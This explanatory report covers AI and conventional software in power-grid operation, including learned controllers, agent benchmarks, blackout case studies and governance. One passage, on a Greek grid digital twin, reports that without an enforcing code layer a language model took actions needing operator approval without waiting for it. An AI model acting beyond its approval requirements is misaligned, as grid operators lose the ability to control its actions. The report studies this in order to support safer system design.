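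*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes simpler copies of a learned agent that are easier for people to understand. Over 100 new three-week simulated runs, the copies lasted 21.7% longer on average than the original and completed 59 runs instead of 37. The study also found that a high total reward could hide brief overloads, which the simulator allows but a control room would want to avoid.

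### Failures missing from training

A learned agent can run a grid well in normal conditions but fail quickly after a fault that was not in its training. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a plain learned agent on a small grid. The agent kept the grid running for an average of 164 out of 200 steps in normal conditions, but for fewer than 50 steps (about four hours) after a forced line outage.

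Malik's remedy is a conventional program, outside the learned part, that simulates each action before it is taken and blocks it if it would overload a line. With this check and a two-level agent that sets broader goals, the grid lasted the full 200 steps after an outage. The evidence is weak, because the stress test had only 20 runs, each less than 17 simulated hours long. Malik also reports success on a larger grid that the agent was not trained on, but describes that grid's size inconsistently.

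The check is still sensible because it doesn't depend on what the agent has learned. But it needs an accurate model of the grid, and if it covers only a short period ahead, it can approve several actions that each look harmless but together cause problems. Real operators also have to keep the grid safe against the next failure before it happens, whereas agents in these tests mostly react after a line has disconnected.

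### Wrong data

An AI controller can also fail because its data are wrong. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, altered the measurements that a learned controller received on a 14-substation grid but left the grid unchanged. With random faults, such as missing readings, the controller kept more than 90% of its usual score and running time in most cases, though it took more actions. With the most damaging targeted disturbance, both fell below 30% of their usual levels.

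A targeted disturbance affects the measurements that matter at that moment, which random errors often miss. An operator that tests its software only with random faults could therefore be far too confident in it. The experiment doesn't show how likely such a disturbance is on a national grid, where an intruder would first have to reach the data and other checks or an engineer might catch the error.

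Forecasts have the same weakness. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) found that small changes to the inputs of a demand forecast could cause a plan for restoring power on a local network to fail. Replacing machine learning with older statistics would not remove the problem. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) describes large errors in an ordinary regression model, which predicts demand from the temperature and the calendar, after someone has tampered with its historical data.

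As a defence, it proposes fitting the model so that suspicious data have less influence. Another defence is to train a controller on disturbed inputs, as *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) does on a standard 123-node test network. Operators can also correct the data before the controller uses them. In *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026), combining noisy measurements with a model of demand kept a simulated grid running substantially longer under the same control rule. This helps with ordinary noise, but if the model and the measurements share a false source, they can agree and both be wrong.

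### Language models at the engineer's desk

Language-model agents have made fast progress on textbook engineering problems. In *Power Systems Agent Benchmark*, Trashchenkov (2026) gave them 41 kinds of task, including setting protective relays and scheduling power stations, and checked the answers by recalculating them. In June 2026 the two strongest agents, using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Cursor's Composer 2.5, each gave an acceptable answer to 81 of 82 problems.

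Cheaper and older models made more mistakes. Their average scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.93 out of 1, and one model scored 0.78 or 0.44 depending on the software that connected it to its tools. One answer gave a fault current a thousand times too small, and some schedules drew more energy from a battery than it held. Operators may have to use these models if security rules prevent them from sending grid data to the best commercial ones.

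All three agents in the main test failed one battery-scheduling task in the same way, so using a second model to check the first would not have caught the error. On another problem, all three agents' answers differed from the official one, and Trashchenkov found that the agents were right and the checking program was wrong. The networks in these tests had only a few nodes, so a high score shows that an agent can apply the method, but not that it can handle a control room's data.

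Searching through a lot of data is harder for AI agents. *PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested them on synthetic records for 761 pieces of equipment, with 13 million hourly measurements and about 25,000 documents. For each question, the agents had five minutes and could use their tools up to 50 times. The best of nine models, GPT-5.6 Sol, got every part of the answer right on 74.2% of questions. It scored between 85% and 89% on questions about one device but 48.7% on questions that required comparing several. Most of the other models almost never got a comparison completely right.

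One model, Kimi K3, retrieved about two thirds of the evidence it needed to compare several pieces of equipment, but answered only 2.7% of these comparison questions correctly. Such comparisons are normal work in a control room, so this weakness matters more than the overall score. However, Wang and colleagues tested analysis of past records, not live control, and newer models may do better.

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) tests whether AI agents keep looking for problems, another habit that engineers need. Agents search for pairs of failures that would overload a simulated grid. They can run only a limited number of detailed checks, so they have to choose pairs well and say what they haven't checked. In the pilot, agents differed in whether they stopped too early and whether they supported their claims with evidence, but the pilot was too limited to rank the models.

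Of these tests, the one closest to a control room assistant's work used a model of the Greek transmission grid. In *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) had a language model choose which calculations to run, while conventional software did the arithmetic. Over 590 runs, the language model chose the right tool 96.5% of the time and completed 93.7% of its tasks, but failed in about 37.

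A separate layer of ordinary code allowed only approved tools, limited the number of steps, required an operator's consent for any action that would have effects outside the analysis, and took every number in the answer from the calculations. These rules held in all 1,416 runs of a further test with four language models. Without the layer, the same model took actions that needed approval without waiting for it. Written instructions to a model therefore cannot replace limits that it is unable to bypass.

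But the layer can't determine whether an approved action is wise. It guarantees that a number comes from a calculation, but the model can still choose the wrong calculation, and an operator can still approve an action without thinking. A test on one modelled grid also can't show how the assistant would perform in a real emergency, when many alarms arrive at once and some data are missing.

### Ninety-six chips in London

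In a live trial in London in December 2025, a program from Emerald AI controlled real electricity demand by managing 96 Nvidia chips in a data centre. National Grid, which owns the high-voltage network in England and Wales but no longer balances the British system, describes the trial in *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* (2026). Over five days, the partners sent the site more than 200 simulated requests to change its power use.

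The software met every request, according to the partners. It cut demand by more than a third in under a minute, and by up to 40% overall, while the most important computing jobs continued. It held demand down for up to ten hours and responded to surges in household demand at half-time in football matches. In a simulated emergency, it shed 30% of the load in about 30 seconds.

This is good evidence that a data centre can follow such requests, but the cluster is far too small to show any effect on the stability of the grid. If each chip and its supporting equipment draw about 1.5 kW, the whole cluster uses about 144 kW, and cutting that by a third saves 48 kW. Covering the 1,400 MW loss that NESO guards against would take about 29,000 such clusters.

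A 30-second response is also too slow to stop the first fall in frequency, so the method would have to follow faster services such as Dynamic Containment. It would be more useful as reserve, or for reducing demand through a long evening with little wind.

National Grid suggests that British data centres could offer more than 2 GW of flexibility by 2030, out of over 6 GW of expected capacity. The estimate assumes roughly the same percentage cut across the whole industry, although some data centres will have much less work that can wait. National Grid and Nvidia also have a commercial interest, since both have invested in Emerald AI.

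A larger trial would also need to test what happens when the request ends. If one program controlled 2 GW of demand and restored all of it at once, the jump would be bigger than the largest sudden loss NESO currently guards against. Data centres could restore their demand in stages, like the car chargers with random delays, but five days with one cluster can't show whether hundreds of sites would do this reliably.

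### Operators who take advice

Most control room designs leave the final decision to a person, which protects the grid only if that person notices bad advice. *WebXAII* (2025), which presents software for running experiments on people and AI, defines over-reliance as a tendency to agree with an AI even when it is wrong. In the experiment it recreates, volunteers solve mazes with an AI's help, and researchers can count how often they accept a wrong answer. This is harder in a control room, where the right answer may become clear only later.

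Evidence from other kinds of work is worrying. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) cites research in which automated advice led to complacency and poorer judgement, even when a person kept formal authority. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) reviews findings that human oversight often turns into a formality. It also cites evidence that AI can improve people's performance on familiar tasks while making failures more common near the limits of their expertise. That pattern would be particularly harmful in grid emergencies, which are rare and unfamiliar.

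A more accurate tool may bring less benefit than expected if operators trust it more and notice a smaller share of its errors. For example, if 6.3% of an assistant's suggestions are wrong, the same as the failure rate in the Greek test, and operators notice two thirds of the errors, about 2.1% of the suggestions lead to a mistake. If a better version is wrong only 2% of the time, but operators trust it so much that they notice just a tenth of its errors, 1.8% of the suggestions still lead to a mistake, which is only slightly fewer than before even though the tool makes about a third as many errors.

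One remedy is to ask operators for their own judgement before showing them the AI's. This could reduce over-reliance on the AI for decisions that can wait a few minutes, but it would be a poor idea in an emergency that leaves only seconds. Another approach is to offer operators a choice. GridOptions, one of the first AI advice tools in a real control room, gives them several plans for relieving overloaded lines and leaves them in full control, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025). Having several plans encourages operators to compare them, but they could still get into the habit of taking the one at the top.

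Between April and June 2025, NESO built prototypes of such tools for the control room and for long-term planning. NESO's *AI First design discovery and prototyping* concludes that a control room tool should offer alerts and suggestions as well as answer questions, and should work by voice as well as by mouse and keyboard. Staff trusted the output more when they could see the reasons for it and trace it to its source. NESO therefore recommends audit trails and access to the underlying data.

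These are useful lessons about design, but the project did not measure whether operators made better decisions or noticed errors. It aimed partly to make people comfortable relying on AI, which is desirable only when the AI is reliable. Alerts can also add to an operator's workload if they are often wrong or arrive during more urgent work.

*Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) points out that experienced operators are increasingly busy and have little time to teach newcomers. It proposes AI assistants that help trainees run simulations without first mastering each program. Trainees might see many more situations this way, or they might never learn to do the analysis themselves. Their performance with the assistant wouldn't show which had happened.

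A training simulator could test how an AI assistant affects operators' performance. Operators would handle the same difficult simulated evenings with and without the assistant, and the organisers would plant a few wrong suggestions and record how many the operators failed to catch. After several months of normal use, the operators would repeat the exercise with the assistant switched off. The test would take only a small part of the time ERCOT's operators already spend on training.

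## What failure reports show

Programs in grid control rooms have already frozen, misread data and sent unintended instructions. The best-documented cases involve ordinary software, not machine learning, but they show how a grid performs when a program its operators rely on goes wrong. The useful details in each case are what failed first, whether software caused the trouble or spread it, whether control was concentrated in one place, and what people did.

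### The alarms that stopped in Ohio

On 14 August 2003 about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. The trouble began in Ohio, in the area run by a utility called FirstEnergy. Its operators depended on a computer system that raised an alarm whenever a line or generator changed state or passed a limit. The official investigation, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, reconstructs the afternoon almost minute by minute:

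- **2:14 pm:** The alarm program stalls while processing an event. New data pile up behind it, and the operators receive no more alarms.
- **2:41 pm:** The server running the program fails, and its software moves automatically to a backup server.
- **2:54 pm:** The backup fails as well, because the alarm program was still stalled when it moved.
- **3:05 to 3:41 pm:** Three high-voltage lines touch overgrown trees and disconnect, one after another.
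- **3:42 pm:** A control room operator tells the computer staff that the alarms are not working.
- **4:06 pm:** The cascade begins.

The backup gave no protection because it ran the same program in the same broken state, a simple case of common-mode failure. The computer staff restarted the main server at 3:08 pm, and its diagnostics indicated that everything was running. The alarms were still not working, but the staff didn't ask the control room about them.

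Most of the system kept collecting accurate data. If the operators had known about the fault, they could have checked the lines screen by screen, although screens that usually refreshed in one to three seconds sometimes took up to 59. But FirstEnergy had no alarm to warn that the alarm system had failed. Some paper chart recorders on the wall drew flat lines while the servers were down, and the investigators found no sign that anyone noticed. A forecast that froze at a plausible value could be just as hard to spot.

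The investigators simulated more than 800 possible failures on the grid as it stood just before the first line disconnected, and none would have broken a limit. With that line out, two of the same failures would have. FirstEnergy then had 26 minutes to act before the second line failed, but it did not study the new risk, partly because its operators did not know they had lost a line.

Control was spread across several organisations. FirstEnergy's neighbours still received correct data from its system, and one of them, the utility AEP, telephoned at 2:32 pm about a line that had briefly disconnected. The FirstEnergy operator had received no alarm for it and dismissed the report. MISO, which coordinated reliability across the region, could not properly assess the state of the grid either, for a different reason. An analyst had switched off the automatic runs of a program to fix a data error,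 then forgot to switch them back on and went to lunch. After somebody noticed, the program failed again because its model included a line that was out of service. It returned to full automatic operation two minutes before the cascade.

Having several control centres gave FirstEnergy several warnings, but nobody put them together. The division helped very little in this case, though a divided system might be expected to be safer than one with a single point of failure.

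Official accounts differ on how much to blame the software. The Task Force counts the computer failures and the contacts with trees as the most important causes. NERC, which oversees the reliability of North American grids, maintains in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) that the causes "did not result from inanimate events" and lay in the decisions of people and organisations. According to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004), the bug was hidden among about four million lines of code. The software's developers eventually traced it to a race condition, in which two processes try to change the same data at the same time.

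Both views are partly right. Overgrown trees, not the bug, started the trouble, and FirstEnergy's staff told investigators that the alarm program had failed before. But the bug blocked the alarm that operators would have received for the first line at 3:05 pm, which hid the trouble long enough for it to spread.

### A hidden shortage in California

In August 2020 a heatwave covered the whole American West. At 6:38 pm on 14 August CAISO declared its most serious level of emergency and told utilities to cut off about 1,000 MW of demand. Some 492,000 customers lost power for 15 minutes to two and a half hours. The next evening CAISO ordered a cut of about 500 MW, which affected 321,000 customers. These were the first cuts it had needed to order for a general shortage since 2001.

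One of the causes was in CAISO's market software. *Preliminary Root Cause Analysis* (CAISO, CPUC and CEC, 2020), a report by the grid operator and two state energy agencies, explains that electricity suppliers bought too little power the day before. For 14 August they bought 3,386 MW less than customers used at the peak. Traders had also sold "virtual" supply, a financial position that has no power station behind it and that they buy back the next day. Virtual trades normally help to keep day-ahead prices close to real-time prices, but these added to the impression that California had power to spare, and the market sold that power to neighbouring states.

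CAISO runs a second calculation to catch such mistakes. It uses CAISO's own demand forecast and ignores the virtual trades. With round numbers, and leaving the virtual trades out, it should work like this:

1. CAISO forecasts demand of 46,000 MW, but suppliers buy only 43,000 MW.
2. Power stations can produce 45,000 MW, so the market finds a surplus of 2,000 MW and sells it as exports.
3. The second calculation adds the exports to CAISO's own forecast and gets 48,000 MW, which is 3,000 MW more than the power stations can produce. It should then refuse to support the exports.

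In August 2020 this check let the exports through. CAISO had earlier changed its software in a way that other market calculations needed, but had also applied the change to this check, where it masked the shortage. CAISO found the error when it reviewed the events of 14 August, and removed the change starting with the market for 5 September.

The effect of the error is hard to judge. CAISO's *Report on system and market conditions, issues and performance* (2020), by its independent market monitor, finds that the day-ahead schedules for those two evenings included about 2,900 MW of exports to the Southwest. CAISO cancelled only about 90 MW of exports on the first day and 30 MW on the second. The exports were much larger than the demand CAISO cut off.

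But California got back about 1,500 MW through the real-time market on the first evening and 550 MW on the second, mostly from the same neighbours. They were in the heatwave too, and would probably have sent less back if CAISO had cancelled the exports. The software error made the shortage worse, but these figures alone don't show by how much.

Other things had gone wrong before the software did. California's planning rules required enough capacity for the peak of an average year plus 15%, but heat this severe comes about once in 35 years. Wind and solar output fell by 5,431 MW in the two hours before the worst moment on 14 August. Several large gas units also failed suddenly on both days. CAISO's demand forecast for the 14th was about 1,000 MW too low, the same amount it later told utilities to cut. But customers also lost power on the 15th, when the forecast was about right, so a better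 demand forecast would not have been enough.

The three agencies found no single root cause. According to T&D World's *CAISO, CPUC, CEC Issue Final Report*, their final report confirmed that extreme weather, planning and market practices all contributed. The market monitor also looked for manipulation and falsely reported plant failures, and found no evidence of either.

People limited the damage. Operators called on about 800 MW of emergency demand reductions on the first evening and arranged about 200 MW of extra transmission capacity with their neighbours. CAISO ordered the blackouts because its reserves had fallen below the required minimum, about 6% of demand. Two days later its staff worked out how the suppliers' purchases and the virtual trades were interacting, and suspended virtual trading for four days. CAISO expected larger shortages from 17 to 19 August, but Californians used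 much less electricity than forecast and it did not have to cut anyone off.

This case comes closest to the feared scenario of one system making one big mistake. Because there was a single central market, one faulty check applied to every export at once, and one correction fixed the problem for all of them.

### An offer that nobody wanted accepted

Britain's bulk dispatch, part of the Open Balancing Platform, went wrong within days of its launch on 12 December 2023. The operator, then called ESO, had designed it to keep engineers involved. According to the launch announcement (ESO, 2023), engineers would choose from a list optimised by the software, then send hundreds of instructions at the press of a button.

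On 20 December ESO (2023) told the industry about four cases in which the software created very expensive instructions for batteries and did not flag them correctly to the engineers. One case led to a "manifest error", the British market's term for an obvious mistake. The fault occurred only when a battery that could change its output very quickly also had an extremely high price, an unusual combination that had not come up in four months of testing.

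Modo Energy's *Balancing Mechanism* (2024) reports that the actions were small but cost as much as £99,000/MWh, and that ESO, the grid operator, stopped using bulk dispatch for batteries after three days. ESO's own figure was £9,999/MWh, but it describes the kind of unit that triggered the fault and may not be the highest price involved. The difference matters little for the total bill, because half a megawatt-hour at the higher price would cost £49,500, while balancing the British grid cost £47.3 million that week.

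Paul Mason of Harmony Energy, a battery developer, told Utility Week that the owners had probably been trying to price themselves out of the market because they did not want to deliver. If so, the £9,999 price was meant to keep the battery from being used. An engineer choosing batteries one at a time would probably have understood that, but the software treated it as an ordinary offer.

The case also shows the limits of human approval. Engineers still approved the instructions, but nobody could check hundreds of them individually in the time available. They relied on the software to flag the strange ones, and the flagging failed. Any AI tool that recommends a long list of actions and highlights the doubtful ones will have the same weakness if one program does both jobs.

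The rest of the platform kept running, and no customer lost power. Engineers went back to instructing batteries by hand, a slower method that still worked and that they still knew how to use. ESO hoped to install a fix before Christmas, after a series of automated tests, and resumed bulk dispatch for batteries on 8 January 2024. Batteries received about 260 instructions a day in the week before that date and about 540 a day in the week after.

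Incorrect data, a less visible version of the problem, has caused most of the price anomalies in Texas. Some errors could go unnoticed for half a year. Because the dispatch software runs every five minutes, such an error might enter more than 50,000 calculations. ERCOT describes its existing checks as slow and prone to mistakes.

These errors caused no blackouts, which is partly why they could last so long. A wrong price does not trip a relay or cut off power. The dispatch program worked correctly each time with the numbers it had, and would have looked normal to anyone watching it. ERCOT is developing a machine-learning detector and reports that, in early results, it found the causes of anomalies faster. Such a detector could make the grid less fragile, as long as people can still investigate the anomalies it misses.

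### Lightning, ice and voltage

Physical failures dominated in other large disturbances, including the two best-known recent ones in Britain and Texas.

On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. Such strikes are common, and the line recovered within moments. But the Hornsea wind farm in the North Sea and a gas power station at Little Barford lost output almost at once, and many small generators on local networks disconnected. Within about a minute and a half, the grid had lost nearly 1,900 MW, but the operator held only enough backup for a loss of about 1,000 MW. The frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, and relays automatically disconnected about 5% of demand.

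Software played a part, though not in the control room. The wind farm's control system reacted badly to the brief voltage disturbance, and the owner later updated its software. The small generators switched off because their protection settings were too sensitive, and the industry has since changed those settings. Some trains also shut down and needed a technician to restart them, so passengers waited for hours even though local networks had restored power to all their customers within 45 minutes. All of this equipment was following fixed rules, as were the relays that automatically saved the rest of the grid.

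The Texas blackouts of February 2021 were a much worse disaster. In a long spell of extreme cold, power stations froze, and so did the wells and pipelines that supplied them with gas. More than 4.5 million people lost power, many of them for days, and the state counted 246 deaths from the storm. Early on 15 February, the frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for more than four minutes. If it had stayed that low for nine minutes, more generators could have disconnected automatically and taken the whole grid down. ERCOT's operators prevented that by ordering utilities to cut off customers, eventually removing up to 20,000 MW of demand. Some of those cuts made the shortage worse because they hit gas facilities that power stations needed but nobody had registered as critical.

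No dispatch program could have found power from plants that had frozen. But while millions of people had no electricity, the market price calculated by the software at times fell to about $1,200/MWh, far below the $9,000 cap, because the calculation did not fully account for the demand that ERCOT had cut off. The state's regulator ordered prices up to the cap. The software had followed its rules, but the people who wrote them had not properly provided for this situation.

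The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 is the most recent of the three and the most unusual. The main problem was voltage rather than frequency. Voltage differs from place to place, so operators have to control it locally. Generators help by producing or absorbing reactive power, energy that moves back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. If the voltage gets too high, generators disconnect to avoid damage. They can then no longer help hold the voltage down, so it rises further and more generators disconnect.

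ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, published the final report of a 49-member panel. The panel found that the blackout of 28 April 2025 had many interacting causes, including oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, rapid reductions in output, and generators disconnecting in Spain. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* notes that rising voltage had never before been part of a cascade of generator disconnections leading to a blackout on the continental European grid.

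Operators had some warning, and in the half-hour before the collapse they damped the oscillations, but the measures they used also raised the voltage. The cascade that started at 12:32 was too fast for people to stop. According to Digital Substation, it took about 90 seconds and cut off all demand in both countries, 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. Restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

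According to Enlit World, the final report on the blackout hardly mentions renewable energy, and most of its recommendations concern voltage control. Many people had blamed wind and solar power in the days after the blackout. ENTSO-E stresses that the remedies are already technically available. Its summary does not list machine learning among the causes.

Most of the AI tools in Britain, Texas and California concern the balance between supply and demand, but the Iberian case shows that a grid with plenty of power can still collapse because of its voltage. A better solar forecast would not have made the generators absorb more reactive power. The case also does not support handing voltage control to a machine-learning system, since the panel complained that operators and plants had not properly used ordinary methods.

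### Remote control as a shared weak point

Attackers have caused blackouts without any AI. In December 2015 intruders took control of the systems of three Ukrainian distribution companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff restored the supply within hours by driving to substations and operating the switches by hand. A year later, an attack on a single transmission substation left part of Kyiv without power for about an hour.

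The attacks on Poland on 29 December 2025 were more scattered. The targets included 30 wind and solar installations and a large combined heat and power plant, according to CERT Polska (2026), the country's computer emergency team. In August 2026 it disclosed that a second such plant had also come under attack that month. SecurityWeek reports that the first plant supplies almost 500,000 customers and that the attacks did not disrupt the electricity supply. *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* reports, however, that they broke the connection through which distribution companies monitored and controlled the sites.

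Thirty separate wind and solar sites are physically less vulnerable than one big power station, but if an intruder can reach them all remotely on the same day, the grid operator has to plan for losing them together. The same is true of batteries that share an optimiser. Tesla trades perhaps 570 MW in Britain. If a faulty update or an intruder switched all of it from full discharge to full charge, the grid would lose that supply and gain the same amount of demand, a change of 1,140 MW. That is within the 1,400 MW loss that NESO currently guards against, but the same failure at a provider with a quarter more capacity would exceed it.

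This weakness can exist without AI, but AI could make it worse, because a program that optimises thousands of devices needs a remote connection to all of them. The Ukrainian recovery depended on equipment that people could still work by hand and staff who knew how to do it. Neither is guaranteed for a fleet of home batteries or car chargers.

### What the record leaves out

Investigators did not name a machine-learning system as the cause in any of these cases. However, these are a few prominent failures, not a survey, and they include only one blackout from 2025 or 2026, the Iberian one. They therefore do not establish whether a machine-learning system caused an outage somewhere in those years.

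Even a full survey could miss the influence of machine learning, because an investigator may list "forecast error" among the causes of a shortage without recording what kind of model made the forecast. A machine-learning forecast that was 1,000 MW too low would then look the same in the record as an engineer's poor guess. The fault would also be harder to trace than the 2003 race condition, which was a mistake in specific lines of code, because a model may make a bad prediction without any line of its code being wrong.

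Near misses are a bigger gap, because operators have to explain a blackout in public but seldom publish mistakes that somebody caught in time. FirstEnergy's earlier alarm failures came out because investigators were already looking into the 14 August blackout. ESO was unusually open about bulk dispatch. Only one of the four faulty cases it described became a manifest error, which suggests that many such faults usually go unreported.

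Suppose an AI assistant gives bad advice 100 times a year. Engineers catch 95 of the mistakes, and four of the other five do no harm because they fall on easy days. The public record then contains one incident. If the engineers grow complacent and catch only 90, the record might contain two. Nobody could tell from one extra incident that twice as many mistakes were getting past the engineers.

A blackout report also has the opposite bias. Investigators start from a disaster and work backwards, so every fault they find looks important. FirstEnergy's alarms had failed on other days without causing a blackout, and retailers in California had surely bought too little power before. The reports do not count those days, and without them nobody can calculate how dangerous each fault is.

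The lack of blackouts blamed on AI is weak evidence that AI is safe, because few learned systems have had enough control over a grid to cause one. The tools that NESO, ERCOT and CAISO have described mostly advise people or are still in development. Conventional software has controlled real grids for decades, so it has had far more chances to fail.

The table sets out the answers for each case.

| Case | What failed first | Part played by software | Was control concentrated? | What people did |
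|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America, August 2003 | FirstEnergy's alarm program, then lines touching trees | Hid the line failures, which let them spread | No; several control centres, none with the full picture | Dismissed or missed warnings for over an hour |
| California, August 2020 | Supply, in extreme heat | A market check hid the shortage and let exports through | Yes, in CAISO's market | Cut off customers to protect reserves; later corrected the check |
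| Britain, December 2023 | Bulk dispatch of batteries | Caused the fault; no blackout | Yes, in one platform | Stopped bulk dispatch for batteries and instructed them by hand |
| Texas, price anomalies | Data going into dispatch | Turned bad data into wrong prices; no blackout | Yes, in ERCOT's dispatch | Took over six months to find some errors |
| Britain, August 2019 | Wind farm and gas plant, after lightning | The wind farm's controls and small generators' settings added to the loss | Partly; one control room, but local relays acted alone | Restored supply within 45 minutes |
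| Texas, February 2021 | Power stations and gas supply, in extreme cold | Did not cause the blackout; set prices too low during it | Yes, but the shortage was physical | Cut off customers in time to prevent a total collapse |
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Voltage control | Machine learning not among the listed causes | No; generators disconnected themselves one after another | Damped oscillations in a way that raised voltage; had no time to stop the cascade |
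| Ukraine, 2015 and 2016 | Security of remote control | Gave attackers a way to switch off power | Partly; each company's control system reached many substations | Restored supply by hand in 2015 |
| Poland, December 2025 | Security of remote control | Gave attackers access to many sites; no loss of electricity supply | No; the sites were separate but open to a coordinated attack | Investigated for months and published the findings |

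## Audits, rules and the ability to take back control

Operators seldom publish their near misses, so outsiders must judge the safety of their AI mostly from how they manage it. The most detailed public assessment is of ERCOT. In April 2026 the accounting and consulting firm KPMG scored ERCOT's management of data and AI at 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, and ERCOT wants to reach 4.6.

Tirupati explains what the levels mean:

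1. **Performed:** people do the work case by case, mostly within single projects, and repair problems more than they prevent them.
2. **Managed:** they plan the work and follow a policy.
3. **Defined:** the whole organisation follows a standard set of processes.
4. **Measured:** it uses statistics to track how well those processes perform.
5. **Optimized:** it uses the statistics to find improvements.

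ERCOT was therefore between improvising and following a plan. The scale does not measure grid reliability. ERCOT's frequency control was far above the required standard in the same year, and a control room can have excellent operators but poor records of its AI models. A low score also doesn't mean that any particular forecast is bad, but it does mean that people are less likely to notice if one gets worse.

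ERCOT's summary of the assessment includes the phrase "AI ahead of guardrails". The gaps it lists include such basics as a register of AI systems, standard controls over each model from development to retirement, and mandatory safety checks before deployment. If a weather company announced that its data had been wrong for a week, an operator without a register would have to ask around to find out which models had used it.

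The target date is "2027+", which sets no firm deadline. Meanwhile, ERCOT planned to introduce three generative AI applications in 2026, the same year it planned to deploy its governance tools. In April its AI policies were still drafts. Small early projects can help staff learn which checks are useful, but a control-room assistant should not be introduced until the checks needed to judge its readiness are in place.

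ERCOT also wants "governance by exception", in which only unusual cases go up to senior committees. This saves time but relies on somebody recognising the unusual cases. ERCOT's battery forecast is displayed on a screen for general awareness. If staff later fed it into the hourly calculation that decides which extra plants to switch on, the same model could do much more damage. Treating every new use of an existing model as an exception would send such changes to the senior committees.

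### New York's inventory

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days and to disclose their AI policies. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, the commission's concerns include hallucinations, configuration errors, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities will have to report twice a year and state whether each model is classical machine learning or generative AI.

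The audit is at an early stage, as the first inventories were due in mid-November. The order is not a finding that any utility has used AI unsafely, and it applies to companies that mostly deliver power, not to the system operator that balances the state's grid. A similar inventory would still be useful in Britain, Texas and California, especially if it included forecasts bought from outside companies.

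New York defines AI very broadly, as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. Taken literally, the definition includes ordinary economic dispatch. A broad definition prevents arguments about what counts as AI, but one risky model could be overlooked in a list of hundreds of harmless ones. The commission could avoid this by also asking what would happen if each model were wrong.

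An inventory doesn't show whether a utility can investigate a mistake. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who believes that most utilities would be unable to trace what information an AI system used, what it did and why. This is one person's opinion, not a survey finding, but being able to trace these things is important.

Conventional dispatch decisions are fairly simple to reconstruct, because the operator saves the offers, forecasts, line limits and software version and can rerun the calculation. A five-minute dispatch runs about 105,000 times a year. If each run needed 50 MB, a year's records would take up about 5 terabytes, which is cheap to store. A language model may give a different answer when asked the same question again, so the operator also has to save the answer, the documents the model retrieved and what the engineer did next.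 Even with these records, it would be harder to establish why something happened than what happened.

### Limits and second opinions

Better records help after a failure, but engineers also need ways to contain one. In its guidance *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (2026), the British energy regulator Ofgem accepts that it may be impossible to determine how uncertain an AI component is. The guidance therefore relies heavily on the people and conventional software around the component to control failures. For example, Ofgem suggests monitoring the AI with a different kind of AI or with a conventional program.

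*Artificial Intelligence* (Dziho, 2026), a presentation for the body that oversees grid reliability in Texas's ERCOT region, describes a model trained to identify points on a small test network that were at risk of voltage problems. The model was right 84% of the time but missed 5 of the 21 points at risk. It could be useful as a quick extra check, but if engineers used it instead of the full calculation, they would miss almost a quarter of the problems at that rate.

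Hard limits on automated instructions are among the cheapest safeguards. After the British bulk dispatch fault of December 2023, an obvious precaution would be a program that held back any battery instruction above, say, £1,000/MWh until an engineer confirmed it. That would have stopped an offer at £9,999/MWh. The program should be separate from the optimiser, so that a fault in one doesn't disable the other. A second limit, on the total change in output from one batch of instructions, would catch many small errors that each looked normal.

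These limits have almost no drawbacks on an ordinary day. In a real shortage, however, prices can rise above the limit for good reason, and engineers would have to confirm many instructions when they were busiest. They could raise the limit before a difficult evening, but they would have to remember to lower it afterwards.

Using forecasts from different suppliers is another safeguard, because comparing them can reveal a fault, though it may do little for accuracy. Suppose two forecasts have errors with a standard deviation of 300 MW each and a correlation of 0.9. Averaging the forecasts reduces the standard deviation of the error to 300 × √((1 + 0.9) ÷ 2) ≈ 292 MW. The gap between the forecasts has a much smaller standard deviation of 300 × √(2 × (1 − 0.9)) ≈ 134 MW. If one supplier's data froze and its forecast drifted 1,000 MW away from the other, the gap would be more than seven times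 its standard deviation, and a simple alarm on the gap would detect it.

Averaging two similar forecasts therefore adds little accuracy, but a gap between them is a good sign that one has gone wrong. If both suppliers used the same weather data and it stopped updating, their forecasts would drift together and no gap would appear. To detect that, the operator needs to compare the forecasts with something that doesn't depend on the weather model, such as measured output.

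Running new software beside the old system is slower but tests the whole program on real data. It finds everyday faults well but is likely to miss rare ones. Heat like that which led to California's blackouts in August 2020 comes about once in 35 years, so a one-year trial has only about a 3% chance of including it. Engineers can partly make up for this by replaying past emergencies. The main drawback is delay. If a tool would save £30 million a year, a year of testing costs up to that much, although the operator could start using the tool earlier by limiting it to small changes.

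Extra reserve can cover a large forecast error whatever caused it, but it is the most expensive of these safeguards. NESO's estimate for the Quartz Solar forecast implies that reserve costs about £36 per megawatt per hour. At that price, holding another 500 MW all year would cost about £158 million, more than five times the estimated saving from the forecast.

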